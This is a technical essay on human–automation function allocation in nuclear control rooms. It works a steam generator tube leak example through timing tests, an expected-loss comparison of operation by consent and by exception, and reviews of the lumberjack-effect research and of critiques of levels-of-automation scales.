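A design that meets all seven requirements could still be too slow. Operation by consent is feasible only if

*time available > detection + diagnosis + approval + execution + margin.*

In ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the time available comes from engineering models of the fault and the plant's response, and the time required comes from task analysis, simulation or observation of operators. Suppose the models show that the crew has 40 minutes from the rupture before leaking water fills generator B. The table compares the time required when the computer works and when it fails at the start.

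| Invented minutes | Computer works | Computer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 | 6 |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 12 |
| Approval, or the crew's own decision | 5 | 3 |
| Execution | 2 | 8 |
| Margin | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 39 |

Both totals are below 40 minutes, so the design passes. If only 35 minutes were available, it would pass only with the computer working, and the designer would have to speed up the manual work or change the plant to allow more time. The manual case also depends on the crew knowing at once that the computer has failed. If they wait 8 minutes for a proposal that never comes, the total rises to 47 minutes, so the specification allows only 5 seconds for the failure alarm.

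For operation by exception, the length of the countdown replaces the approval time, so a shorter countdown makes the test easier to pass.

The designer must also specify when the time window starts. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* measures it from the reactor trip. At Palo Verde, that would have excluded about the first ten minutes of the leak.

The starting point matters even more under a UK rule for faults the plant's design must withstand. Under this rule, the safety case should not need operator action for about 30 minutes. ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the operator becomes aware of the need for action, whereas the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the start of the fault. If the count starts with the fault, a crew isolating B by hand begins the valve work at minute 30 and finishes at minute 38, just in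 time. If it starts at detection, at minute 6, the crew begins at minute 36 and finishes at minute 44, which is too late.

The 30-minute figure is a deliberately cautious assumption. For probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely different accidents are, ONR wants a best estimate of how long the crew would take.

Either approach depends on realistic measurements. Half of all responses take longer than the median, so a design that only just passes with median times would fail about half the time. Simulator exercises can also make a diagnosis look too easy. After the Palo Verde event, the NRC's inspectors found that the plant's simulated tube ruptures always had at least one radiation monitor in alarm. Diagnosis times from those exercises would have been a poor guide to an event in which the alarms cleared or came late.

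### Comparing consent with exception

If consent and exception both pass the time test, a designer can compare their expected losses. An option's expected loss is the sum, over each kind of mistake, of the mistake's probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies the same principle to choosing whether a person or automation should detect a failure. That method requires the rates of missed failures and false alarms for both, the losses and benefits from their decisions, and the probability that a failure is present.

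Comparing consent with exception takes seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a proposal is wrong | 0.01 |
| m | Chance that the operator does not approve a right proposal in time | 0.05 |
| a | Chance that the operator approves a wrong proposal | 0.3 |
| v | Chance that the operator vetoes a right proposal | 0.01 |
| w | Chance that the operator vetoes a wrong proposal | 0.5 |
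| Co | Cost of omission, when the leak continues | 1 |
| Cw | Cost of wrong action, when the computer isolates an undamaged generator | To be compared |

The expected losses per proposal are:

- Consent: (1 − q)·m·Co + q·a·Cw
- Exception: (1 − q)·v·Co + q·(1 − w)·Cw

In each formula, the first part covers right proposals that the computer does not carry out and the second covers wrong proposals that it does. With the invented values:

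- Consent: 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.3 × Cw = 0.0495 + 0.003 Cw
- Exception: 0.99 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 × Cw = 0.0099 + 0.005 Cw

The two expected losses are equal when 0.0396 = 0.002 Cw, so Cw = 19.8. Consent has the lower expected loss if isolating the wrong generator is more than 19.8 times as bad as letting the leak continue. If it is 10 times as bad, the expected loss per proposal is 0.0795 with consent and 0.0599 with exception, so exception is better. At 50 times, the losses are 0.1995 and 0.2599, so consent is better.

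The threshold is sensitive to the inputs.

| Change from the invented values | Consent is better once Cw exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 19.8 |
| Operators miss fewer right proposals: m = 0.02 | 4.95 |
| Operators veto fewer wrong proposals: w = 0.2 | 7.92 |
| Operators approve more wrong proposals: a = 0.45 | 79.2 |
| The computer is more reliable: q = 0.001 | 199.8 |
| The computer is more reliable and operators check less: q = 0.001, a = 0.45 | 799.2 |

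As the computer becomes more reliable, requiring approval prevents fewer wrong actions but still delays right ones. The case for consent weakens further if operators respond by checking less. With these values, once operators approve at least half of the wrong proposals, consent prevents no more wrong actions than exception does, and it still misses more right ones.

Where a system that assists operators could affect nuclear safety, ONR generally prefers that a person start or confirm the recommended action, and it advises against automatic action with a time window for a veto. It also expects automatic protection against fast faults. Fast faults therefore call for full automation and slower ones for consent, which leaves little room for operation by exception in safety functions. A company that wanted a veto window would have to argue against ONR's preference, and could use a calculation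 like the one above as part of its case.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas assign no cost to a wrong proposal that the crew rejects, although the leak continues while the crew looks for the right generator. Adding the omission cost in those cases raises the threshold only from 19.8 to 20.8. A more important limitation is that the formulas leave out leaks for which the computer makes no proposal. Under either design, crews used to waiting for a proposal may be slow to act on their own suspicion.

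The formulas also use averages, which hide differences between events. A faulty monitor that misleads the computer may mislead the operator too, so wrong proposals may be most common when operators are least able to recognise them. Using a single value for the harm of a wrong action hides similar differences, since the crew might reopen the valves on A within a minute or not notice the mistake for an hour.

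The inputs are hard to measure because tube ruptures are rare and wrong proposals should be even rarer. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 proposals are wrong, a test team would need about 300 independent trials without an error. The team could run these trials in a simulator, but only for the faults that someone thought to include.

Estimating how often operators approve wrong proposals requires showing wrong proposals to licensed crews, who may check more carefully if they suspect a test. Suppose 20 crews are each shown one wrong proposal and 6 approve it. The estimate is 0.3, as in the example, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.54. The threshold for consent is about 10 at the lower end of that interval, while consent is never better at the upper end, so a respectable simulator study could leave the choice open.

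Analysts can also predict human errors with human reliability methods, but those predictions need testing too. The NRC describes an international study in which teams applied different methods to the same operator actions. Crews performed the actions in the Halden research simulator in Norway, and independent experts compared the results with the predictions. Nine of the actions came from steam generator tube ruptures. A designer who used one of these methods for the tube leak would also have to show that it works for approving and vetoing a computer's proposals.

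### The risk of handing over control

The expected-loss comparison also omits what happens when control passes between the computer and the crew. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) requires, as the essential criterion for high levels of automation, that the transfer of control in either direction carry an acceptable risk. The criterion is meant for plants where artificial intelligence shares control of hazardous processes with people, or controls them under supervision, and it assumes that the technology itself is suitable.

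In a 2010 incident at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant, the transfer of control rods from automatic to manual control was incomplete, and the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

Mascherona and colleagues set out four steps for making the risk acceptable.

1. Find the possible causes of a bad transfer through a hazard analysis, and deal with them.
2. Apply established good practice, including industry standards.
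3. Add safety margins and further layers of defence against causes that the analysis may have missed.
4. Where necessary, use probabilistic analysis to show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

The first three steps follow the British legal duty to reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The fourth is there because a risk can satisfy that duty and still be high.

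The hazard analysis uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how each control action could be unsafe, for instance if it is omitted or performed too late. It identifies unsafe behaviours by both the machine and the operator. The machine may request a takeover too late or stop checking itself before the transfer is complete. The operator may take over without knowing the current state of the plant, leave the transfer unfinished, or give control back while the original problem persists.

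The tube-leak specification omits one item on this list: its seven requirements cover failure of the computer and the change to manual control, but not the return to automatic. An operator could restart the computer while the monitor that gave it false readings was still faulty. The specification needs an eighth requirement: *the computer shall not accept control while a fault that caused a takeover remains, and shall display that fault*. To test this, the team would take over from the computer because of a failed monitor, then try to return control before repairing the monitor.

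The criterion is less useful for choosing between levels. Mascherona and colleagues have not applied their method to a real plant, though they suggest automated reactor start-up as a first case. They also limit the takeover problem to two levels on their scale, shared and supervisory control. Operation by consent has no obvious place on that scale, because the operator makes the decision, as in the lower level of decision support, but the computer sends the commands. A designer who classed it as decision support could wrongly conclude that the criterion did not apply. Even if takeover is safe, an operator can still mistakenly approve isolating A, since this can happen without any transfer of control.

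### What an assessor would ask to see

An assessor would probably begin with the record of how the team chose the levels. ONR expects this record to show which criteria decided each allocation and how the team justified its trade-offs. If the plant inherited the division of work from an earlier reactor, the company should show that it has reconsidered that division. ONR also warns against giving a task to operators merely because the technology cannot do it reliably, since people may not be able to either.

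For the tube leak, an assessor could then ask for evidence on these points:

- *Time.* Which plant model produced the 40 minutes, when does the clock start, and which crews produced the other times? Do they include slow crews and a failed computer?
- *The proposal.* Does the screen show the generators that the computer rejected, how uncertain it is, and how its recommendation might change if a missing sensor came back?
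- *Disagreement.* How does an operator choose a different generator, and do warnings or extra steps discourage it?
- *Failure.* How does the crew learn that the computer has failed or become unreliable, and how often do they practise without it?
- *Return to automatic.* How do operators know when it is safe to restore the computer, and could restoring it upset the plant?
- *Workload.* If the company plans to give the operators other duties, has it first shown that the computer reduces their work? Those duties could draw attention away from the computer.
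- *Trust.* Do operators know the conditions in which the computer is less reliable, and do they check it more carefully then?

The assessor would also want results from trials of the whole system, with operators, procedures and equipment working together. ONR expects such trials for a new reactor control room, but it accepts that they are artificial and can miss problems that appear only in real use, so it also looks for monitoring after the system enters service. For the tube leak, the plant could record how long operators take to approve proposals during training and how often they catch wrong ones. If approval times fell from two minutes to five seconds while more wrong proposals got through, the company would have to reconsider the value of *a* in its safety case.

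## Do the levels predict how operators perform?

Anyone who chooses a level of automation for the tube leak is also predicting how the crew will perform. The usual prediction, known as the lumberjack effect, is that more automation makes routine work better and easier but reduces situation awareness and makes recovery harder when the automation fails.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrate the prediction with a computer that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. While the computer works, surgeons with a more automated version should be faster and more accurate than those with a less automated one. If it fails or makes an error, they should do worse.

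Suppose one control room crew has a computer that diagnoses a leak and proposes isolating generator B, while another has only a display of the four radiation readings. The crew with the computer should be faster to isolate B when the computer is working. If the computer freezes during a rupture, that crew should be slower than the one that always reads the display.

Testing the whole forecast requires at least two degrees of automation, and measurements of performance on the same task both while the automation works and after it fails. Many of the experiments lack one of these.

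### Experiments with students

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes one of the best-known tests. Endsley and Kaber, whose ten-level scale EPRI later used, had thirty people perform a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times during the trials.

People benefited most when the computer implemented the chosen option, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, people who had not been implementing the options themselves recovered less well. This is the predicted trade-off, and it suggests that moving from level 4 to level 5 of the 2000 list, which hands over only the implementation, may still make operators worse at recovering from a failure.

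Two other results fit the forecast less well. When the computer selected the option, workload fell but situation awareness rose, and performance improved only slightly. When the person and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either worked alone. Joint generation lies between manual and automatic generation on any scale of automation, so a steady trade-off cannot explain why it produced worse performance than both.

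### Combining 18 experiments

Because individual experiments gave conflicting results, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so the team used rank orders.

1. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual control at the bottom.
2. They ranked the same conditions by result, and gave tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly.
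3. They calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to +1, when they match.
4. They averaged tau across the experiments and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

Without ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which tie. Two of the three pairs are then in the same order, and the usual correction for ties gives a tau of 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

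| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

All five averages have the predicted sign, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The benefit in routine work is well supported. The losses in recovery and situation awareness rest on fewer experiments, and the result for situation awareness is barely significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would double its p-value to about 0.10.

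One of the 18 experiments, published by Kaber, Onal and Endsley in 2000, has a nuclear setting. Students controlled a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear materials, with varying amounts of help from a computer. The results fit every part of the forecast. Tau was +0.32 for routine performance, −0.41 for performance after a breakdown, −0.78 for workload and −0.63 for situation awareness. However, the students only had to control the robot, whereas a control room crew also has to deal with alarms, procedures and one another.

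Ranking the conditions from least to most automated loses a good deal of information, because it can hide effects that depend on which job the computer does. For Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, the team calculated a tau of +0.80 for workload, meaning workload rose with automation, although the original abstract reports lower workload when the computer selected the option. For recovery they calculated 0.03, practically no relationship, although Endsley and Kaber had found that automating implementation made recovery worse.

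The most useful result for designers comes from six experiments that compared automation that helps people understand a situation with automation that helps them choose an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a difficult takeover would be a serious concern. They also doubted the rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase seemed to add some risk.

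For the tube leak, this favours a computer that names generator B over one that also proposes closing its valves. But the value of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure performance after a breakdown. Two experiments are a reason to test operation by consent carefully, but too little evidence to reject it.

### Do the results apply to trained operators?

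Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. They took the results of these four from the meta-analysis and found little support for the forecast. The table gives the values of tau most relevant to the forecast, with a dash where an experiment had no such measure.

| Participants and task | Routine performance | Recovery | Situation awareness |
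|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel planning drone routes, outside their own speciality | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel supervising several drones in a futuristic scenario | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers in a medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in a full-scope flight simulator | +1 | – | – |

Jamieson and Skraaning remarked that removing these experiments would presumably make the forecast look better for simple laboratory tasks. The published values support this, since the average tau for routine performance rises from 0.51 to 0.66 without the experiments.

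The table is much weaker evidence that the forecast is wrong. A zero means only that the researchers found no significant difference, and some of the samples were tiny. The drone-routing experiment had six participants. The experiment on supervising several drones had three people at each level, and performance tended to be worse under high automation, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Only the air traffic experiment measured recovery.

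Wickens and colleagues accepted that the shortage of real operators in realistic settings was an obvious drawback of the meta-analysis, but they disagreed with Jamieson and Skraaning about how far the later nuclear experiments filled that gap.

### Four nuclear simulator studies

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four studies from full-scope nuclear simulators. Three came from the Halden laboratory in Norway, and the fourth used FITNESS, the French prototype control room.

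In the 2009 Halden study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, so the researchers expected them to lose track of events.

A process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to fall out of the loop. The researchers also used measurements of situation awareness and task performance, video, simulator logs and interviews. They identified 17 probable out-of-the-loop events and 127 cases in which the crew had stayed in the loop. After specialists reviewed the 17 events, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But the experiment varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty, not the level of automation, so it cannot show whether the same crews would have done better with less automation.

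A 1998 Halden study compared scenarios with high and low automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted the scenarios into the two groups. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce this sorting from the simulator's records by measuring how often, and for how long, controllers, protections and automatic programs had acted. In some versions they subtracted the work that operators had taken over by hand.

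Different formulas ranked the scenarios differently, and nearly any classification was possible. None of them matched the experts' judgement. By design, the tasks varied along with the automation, as they do in a real plant, so the study's results cannot separate the effects of the two.

The FITNESS experiment of 2002 compared three degrees of procedure automation. Routine work was more efficient with the automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014). The degree of automation had no significant effect on situation awareness, workload or the handling of failures.

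The benefit in routine work fits the forecast, but the other results are hard to interpret. Judging from the statistics, there were only six participants if each person used all three versions. Jamieson and Skraaning say that most were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the computer-based procedure, but a later table in the same slides lists the participants as licensed operators.

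### The experiment with licensed crews

The strongest of the four studies is a second experiment from 2002, run at Halden. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, used it as a direct test of the lumberjack effect. Eight licensed crews of three carried out realistic procedures for testing a plant's pressure relief system. Each crew worked manually and with three degrees of procedure automation. In every scenario, a valve stayed open when it should have closed, and the crew had to notice and deal with the fault.

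Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of the forecast. Workload did not fall significantly, and crews with more automation were not significantly worse at handling the fault.

Jamieson and Skraaning reported a large effect on situation awareness, with a partial eta squared of 0.30. This statistic compares the variation that goes with the automation to that variation plus the remaining error:

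*partial eta squared = effect variation / (effect variation + error variation).*

Jamieson and Skraaning explained in their earlier paper that the value of 0.30 came from a linear contrast, a test of whether the scores rise steadily from one level to the next. The overall comparison of the four conditions gave F(3,63) = 2.68, which corresponds to a partial eta squared of only 3 × 2.68 / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11. For the operators' ratings of their difficulties, the same calculation gives 0.20, which matches the published value.

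A linear contrast is a reasonable test of a forecast about a steady trend. But the overall comparison was borderline significant, with a p-value of about 0.05, so simply calling the effect large overstates the evidence. The direction of the effect is less doubtful than its size, since the meta-analysis's ranking method gives this experiment a tau of +1 for situation awareness.

### Was it a proper test?

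Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. Repeating the experiment with more crews would address only one, that the experiment was too small. Three others are about method, and the remaining one concerns how much weight to give ratings that both sides accept as data.

Their main objection is that the Halden study tested the wrong kind of failure. The forecast is about people losing automation they have relied on, or being misled by it, but at Halden a plant valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A system designed to help crews through a procedure might well help them find a stuck valve, so it is unsurprising that the study found no harm.

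Jamieson and Skraaning classified this result in two ways. In their earlier table, they entered a zero for the experiment under routine performance and left recovery blank. In their 2020 paper, they treated the handling of the valve fault as failure performance and said they had no routine measure. Either label is defensible because the fault was in the plant, not the automation. But the label determines whether the result counts against the predicted benefit or the predicted harm.

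One of the five objections is that the experiment did not measure routine performance. Without that measure, it could not show a trade-off even if it had measured recovery perfectly. Crews might do equally well after a failure at every level, but the forecast also concerns how much better they did before the failure.

The dispute about situation awareness is about the questionnaire used to measure it. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant measurements were. Wickens and colleagues argued that this partly tests general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and operators did not have to report its position. Ratings given at the end may also reflect what operators worked out after the fault, instead of what they knew when it occurred.

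Jamieson and Skraaning had answered a similar criticism by pointing out that the questionnaire detected differences between scenarios in another Halden experiment. This shows that it measures something about how operators understand a situation, but not that their answers track the current state of the plant, which is what matters in a takeover.

The operators' own ratings conflict with the questionnaire results. When asked about problems linked to being out of the loop, operators reported more difficulty with the procedures as automation increased (F(3,63) = 5.12). Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance did not get worse, but Wickens and colleagues considered them the most relevant data in the experiment. The ratings deserve more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning gave them because crews might notice that they are losing track before it causes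 a measurable error, although people can also misjudge their own performance.

A rough calculation supports the objection about sample size. Suppose the level of automation does affect how crews handle a failure, and the average difference between two levels is half the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences. A simple comparison using eight crews would detect this effect less than a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 34 crews. Jamieson and Skraaning noted that similar Halden experiments had found the expected effects, but an experiment can be large enough to show differences between easy and hard scenarios and still miss a moderate effect of automation.

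Practice may have made any harm harder to see. A crew that had found one stuck valve would probably look for another in the next scenario. Varying the order of the conditions helps spread this learning across them, but it cannot make later failures as surprising as the first.

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems, but their experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. It gives designers some reason to think that automating a test procedure need not make a trained crew worse at finding a plant fault. Whether the crew would cope if the procedure computer failed is a separate question. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the model's application to real work remained unsettled.

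### What counts as an automation failure?

The stuck valve led to a wider dispute about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had not explained well enough what they meant by "automation failure", and so were confused about which failures could test a prediction. They criticised some definitions as too narrow and others as too broad, described three aviation safety events that a narrow definition handles badly, and proposed a taxonomy of failures.

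The narrow definition covers automation that stops working or makes an error, and a broader one also covers automation that does not do what people expect. The table shows how both apply to the running example.

| Event | Narrow definition | Broader definition |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure computer freezes. | Failure | Failure |
| A faulty monitor leads the computer to propose isolating A. | Failure | Failure |
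| The computer correctly commands the valve on B to close, but the valve sticks. | No failure of the procedure computer | Failure, if the crew assumes the valve has closed |
| The pressuriser controller works as designed and hides a small leak. | No failure | Failure, if the crew takes a steady level to mean there is no leak |

Even the narrow definition is hard to apply consistently. Slides published by the National Academies list a stuck hydraulic valve as a hardware failure of automation, alongside software failures and cases in which a person misunderstands what the automation is doing. By that list, the Halden fault might be an automation failure if the researcher counts the valve as part of the automated system.

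Skraaning and Jamieson's paper drew fifteen commentaries. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wanted to widen the study of these responses to include all the people and machines that work together. In the tube leak example, that would mean studying how the whole crew responds to a frozen computer, including how the supervisor learns of the failure and who takes over the computer's tasks.

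*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should mainly specify how displays show the automation's state and behaviour, both when the automation fails and when it works as designed but an unsafe event still follows. The pressuriser controller is an example of the second case.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the limits of the concept of automation failure as researchers expand the boundaries of the system, and saw benefits in allowing several definitions. That is sensible as long as each experiment states which definition it uses. If any unexpected problem counts as an automation failure, two experiments may both claim to test recovery even though one freezes the computer and the other jams a valve.

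Reanalyzing the Halden data cannot settle which definition is right, but a new experiment could show whether the difference matters by giving crews both a frozen computer and a stuck valve at each level of automation. If more automation slowed recovery from the frozen computer but not from the stuck valve, Jamieson and Skraaning's result and the lumberjack effect would be compatible.

### Consent compared with exception

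In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared management by consent with management by exception, which they treated as the higher level. This choice matters most for the tube-leak specification. Each participant used a computer-based procedure at both levels to carry out a simulated emergency procedure.

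The forecast is for lower workload under exception, but the measures gave conflicting results. Participants responded faster to a second task under exception, which suggests that the procedure left them more attention to spare. However, their own ratings during the work and their heart rate variability both indicated higher workload under exception.

Several of the effects had a Cohen's d between 0.4 and 0.6, meaning that the averages for the two levels differed by about half a standard deviation on those measures. Researchers usually call this a medium effect. Differences too small to matter are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the disagreement.

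Schreck and colleagues suggested that people may work differently under consent and exception. The time pressure of exception could be stressful even if it frees them for other tasks. A designer would choose exception based on response times alone, but consent based on ratings.

Workload ratings also tended to be lower with the automated procedure than in an earlier study of conventional operation. This comparison is weaker than the one between consent and exception because the people and conditions in the two studies could have differed as well as the automation.

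The results concern workload and trust, so they cannot provide the specification's missing estimates of how often operators approve wrong proposals or veto right ones. They do show that "exception reduces workload" is too simple an assumption for a safety case unless the case states how workload was measured.

### Finding enough participants

Licensed crews are scarce, and an experiment with 34 of them would be expensive. The NRC has therefore studied whether novices can stand in for experts on some common control room tasks. It ran three large experiments to develop a method for using novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. A former operator on the research team acted as the senior reactor operator, which made it possible to compare the experiments.

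Novices such as students might be adequate stand-ins for operators when measuring how long it takes to find a radiation reading on a new display. They are less likely to show whether an experienced operator would reject a plausible but wrong diagnosis, because that depends on knowing how a real leak develops. Researchers would have to check each kind of task separately before relying on novices for it.

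Developers of advanced reactors also have economic reasons to consider more automation, as *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) points out. A simulator that lets researchers change the level of automation while keeping the plant and procedure the same would avoid the problem in the 1998 Halden study, where the tasks changed along with the automation. For the tube leak, researchers could give different crews the same rupture with a diagnostic aid, operation by consent or operation by exception. They could then make the computer freeze for some crews and propose the wrong generator for others.

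## Can autonomy be measured on a single scale?

People use levels of automation to label how a crew and its automation divide the work, list options early in a design, rank designs, and predict how a crew will perform. The evidence on whether the levels predict trained crews' performance is unsettled, but a scale could still serve the other purposes. Some critics doubt even that, because they think autonomy has too many independent parts for one scale to measure. Their objections vary in strength, and each applies more to some uses than to others.

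### 625 profiles and one number

If a designer grades each of the four stages from 0 (the operator works unaided) to 4 (the machine does everything), there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible profiles.

One profile is clearly more automated than another only if it is at least as high in every stage and higher in at least one. Few pairs meet that condition:

- Within one stage, there are 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 ways to choose two grades so that the first is no higher than the second.
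- Across four stages there are 15⁴ = 50,625 ways. In 625 of them the two profiles are identical, which leaves 50,000 pairs that can be ranked.
- There are 625 × 624 / 2 = 195,000 pairs of different profiles in total.

Only about 26 percent of the pairs can be ranked. In the other 145,000 pairs, each profile is higher than the other in at least one stage.

A designer could add up the four grades to get a single score, but 85 different profiles share the middle score of 8. The score also depends on how much weight each stage gets. The table shows two designs for isolating steam generator B, with illustrative grades.

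| Stage | Push-button design | Proposal design |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 1: a screen shows the readings from all four generators | 4: the computer selects the relevant readings |
| Analysing it | 0: the operator works out that B is leaking | 4: the computer names B |
| Selecting an action | 0: the operator decides to isolate B | 3: the computer proposes isolating B |
| Carrying it out | 4: the operator presses one button and the automation sends every command | 2: the automation sends one command at a time and waits for approval before each |
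| Total | 5 | 13 |

Both designs fit the NRC's definition of operation by consent, because the automation acts only when an operator directs it to. With equal weights, the proposal design is far more automated. If the last stage counts more than five times as much as each of the others, the push-button design is more automated. A designer who worried mainly about unwanted valve movements might choose such weights.

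The two designs also fail differently. If the computer freezes, the push-button crew loses a shortcut but still knows which generator is leaking, while the other crew may lose its diagnosis. A test team that knew only that a design used operation by consent would not know which failure to prepare for.

Even a single stage can contain several levels of automation. Christopher Miller (2017) used e-mail filtering to argue that one label for a whole system, or for one stage of a component, hides what the system does. A filter might delete one message without notice, move another to a junk folder for the user to check, and leave a third in the inbox.

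Every classification discards detail, which matters only if that detail affects the decision at hand. Miller accepted that dividing a continuous range into levels can be productive when it removes distractions and keeps the relationships that explain behaviour. But he thought researchers did not yet know enough about people and automation to choose which details to discard, and needed better models before they could draw up a good scale. Wickens was more optimistic, and argued that simplifying some parts of the degree-of-automation model and elaborating others would answer some of the doubts about its use in design.

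Because so many profiles are possible, one number cannot rank or specify whole designs. This is much less of a problem when a level describes a single decision, such as who must approve closing the valve on B.

### Features that combine freely

Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report in which a working group on flight deck automation found that several airlines had begun with rigid definitions of levels of automation, arranged in a simple hierarchy. After using these definitions in training and in flight, several concluded that the hierarchy did not exist.

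A single scale was difficult to apply because pilots can select the parts of the automation separately. The autopilot moves the aircraft's controls, while the flight director only displays guidance. The autothrottle sets engine thrust, and the flight management system handles the planned route. If each of these four could simply be on or off, there would be 16 combinations, but a scale that added one feature at a time would have only five levels. It would also have no level for a pilot who flew by hand with only the autothrottle on, unless the autothrottle was the first feature added.

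The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. This is better evidence than a theoretical objection because the airlines had used the levels before giving them up. However, they had used them to tell pilots how to operate existing equipment, so their experience does not show that levels are useless to an engineer deciding what equipment to build.

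The oil and gas industry reached a similar conclusion about design. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, said the society's section on drilling automation had spent five or six meetings reviewing levels of automation, including the 1978 list and Endsley and Kaber's scale. Chapman asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. In reply to a question from Jamieson, who was present, Chapman said the section considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

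The engineers' silence in the meeting is weak evidence, and the account comes from a critic of the levels. But the engineers had a practical reason to want a working scale and had spent several meetings looking for a use for one.

A defender can answer both cases by using several scales, one for each stage or each piece of equipment. An airline could then grade the autopilot and the autothrottle separately. This describes the automation more accurately but gives up the single scale, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that it would improve predictions.

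Nuclear plants add a further complication because physical processes, rather than people or machines, perform some of their functions. After a tube rupture, natural circulation can help cool the core as heated water rises and cooler water sinks, which keeps the water flowing without a pump. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by NRC staff, describes cooling as "allocated" to this physical process, while the operator or a computer monitors it. The review finds no clear place for such arrangements in the qualitative methods, most of which descend from the 1978 list or the 2000 model. A reactor that relied on natural circulation might need little action from its crew yet have very little automation.

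Because designers can combine features freely, no single level can describe a whole cockpit, control room or plant. They can still assign a level to one piece of equipment doing one job.

### Control and automation as separate axes

On a one-dimensional scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman had included such a scale in his own textbook but rejected it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He put computer automation on one axis and human control on the other, which gives four combinations of high and low.

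| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Surgical robots that let a surgeon make more precise cuts |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

Shneiderman wanted designers of systems for complex, poorly understood tasks to aim for both high human control and high automation. He accepted that some tasks need a different balance. A person who plays the piano for pleasure does not want a machine to take over, and an airbag has to work before anyone can intervene. A reactor trip is like the airbag because it also has to work before operators can intervene.

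He also placed danger zones at the edges of the chart. His example of excessive automation was Boeing 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down. It depended on a single sensor, the manual did not describe it, and pilots had no training in overriding it. Excessive human control is also dangerous, so designers add interlocks. For example, an aircraft's reverse thrusters work only after a landing-gear sensor indicates that the aircraft is on the ground.

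The tube leak shows how control and automation can vary separately. Suppose a computer selects generator B and offers two buttons, "approve" and "reject". A designer could add a button for choosing another generator, a way to mark a monitor as faulty and a button that stops the sequence. These additions would give the operator more control without changing how much the computer does. Both versions would be at level 5 of the 2000 list.

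For a single permission, though, giving the automation more authority does leave the operator with less. A designer who moves control of a valve from level 5 to level 6 allows it to close without the operator's approval and leaves the operator only a veto. Better displays may help the operator use that veto, but they do not restore the power to approve.

Shneiderman's axes also have no units. A designer could place both a five-minute veto and a required approval in the high-control half of the chart, although if the operator does not respond, the action goes ahead under the veto but not under the approval requirement. The framework is a good answer to the argument that a plant must reduce its operators' control to automate more, but it cannot replace the levels in a specification, which has to state who can authorise each action.

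### What the operator and the machine need from each other

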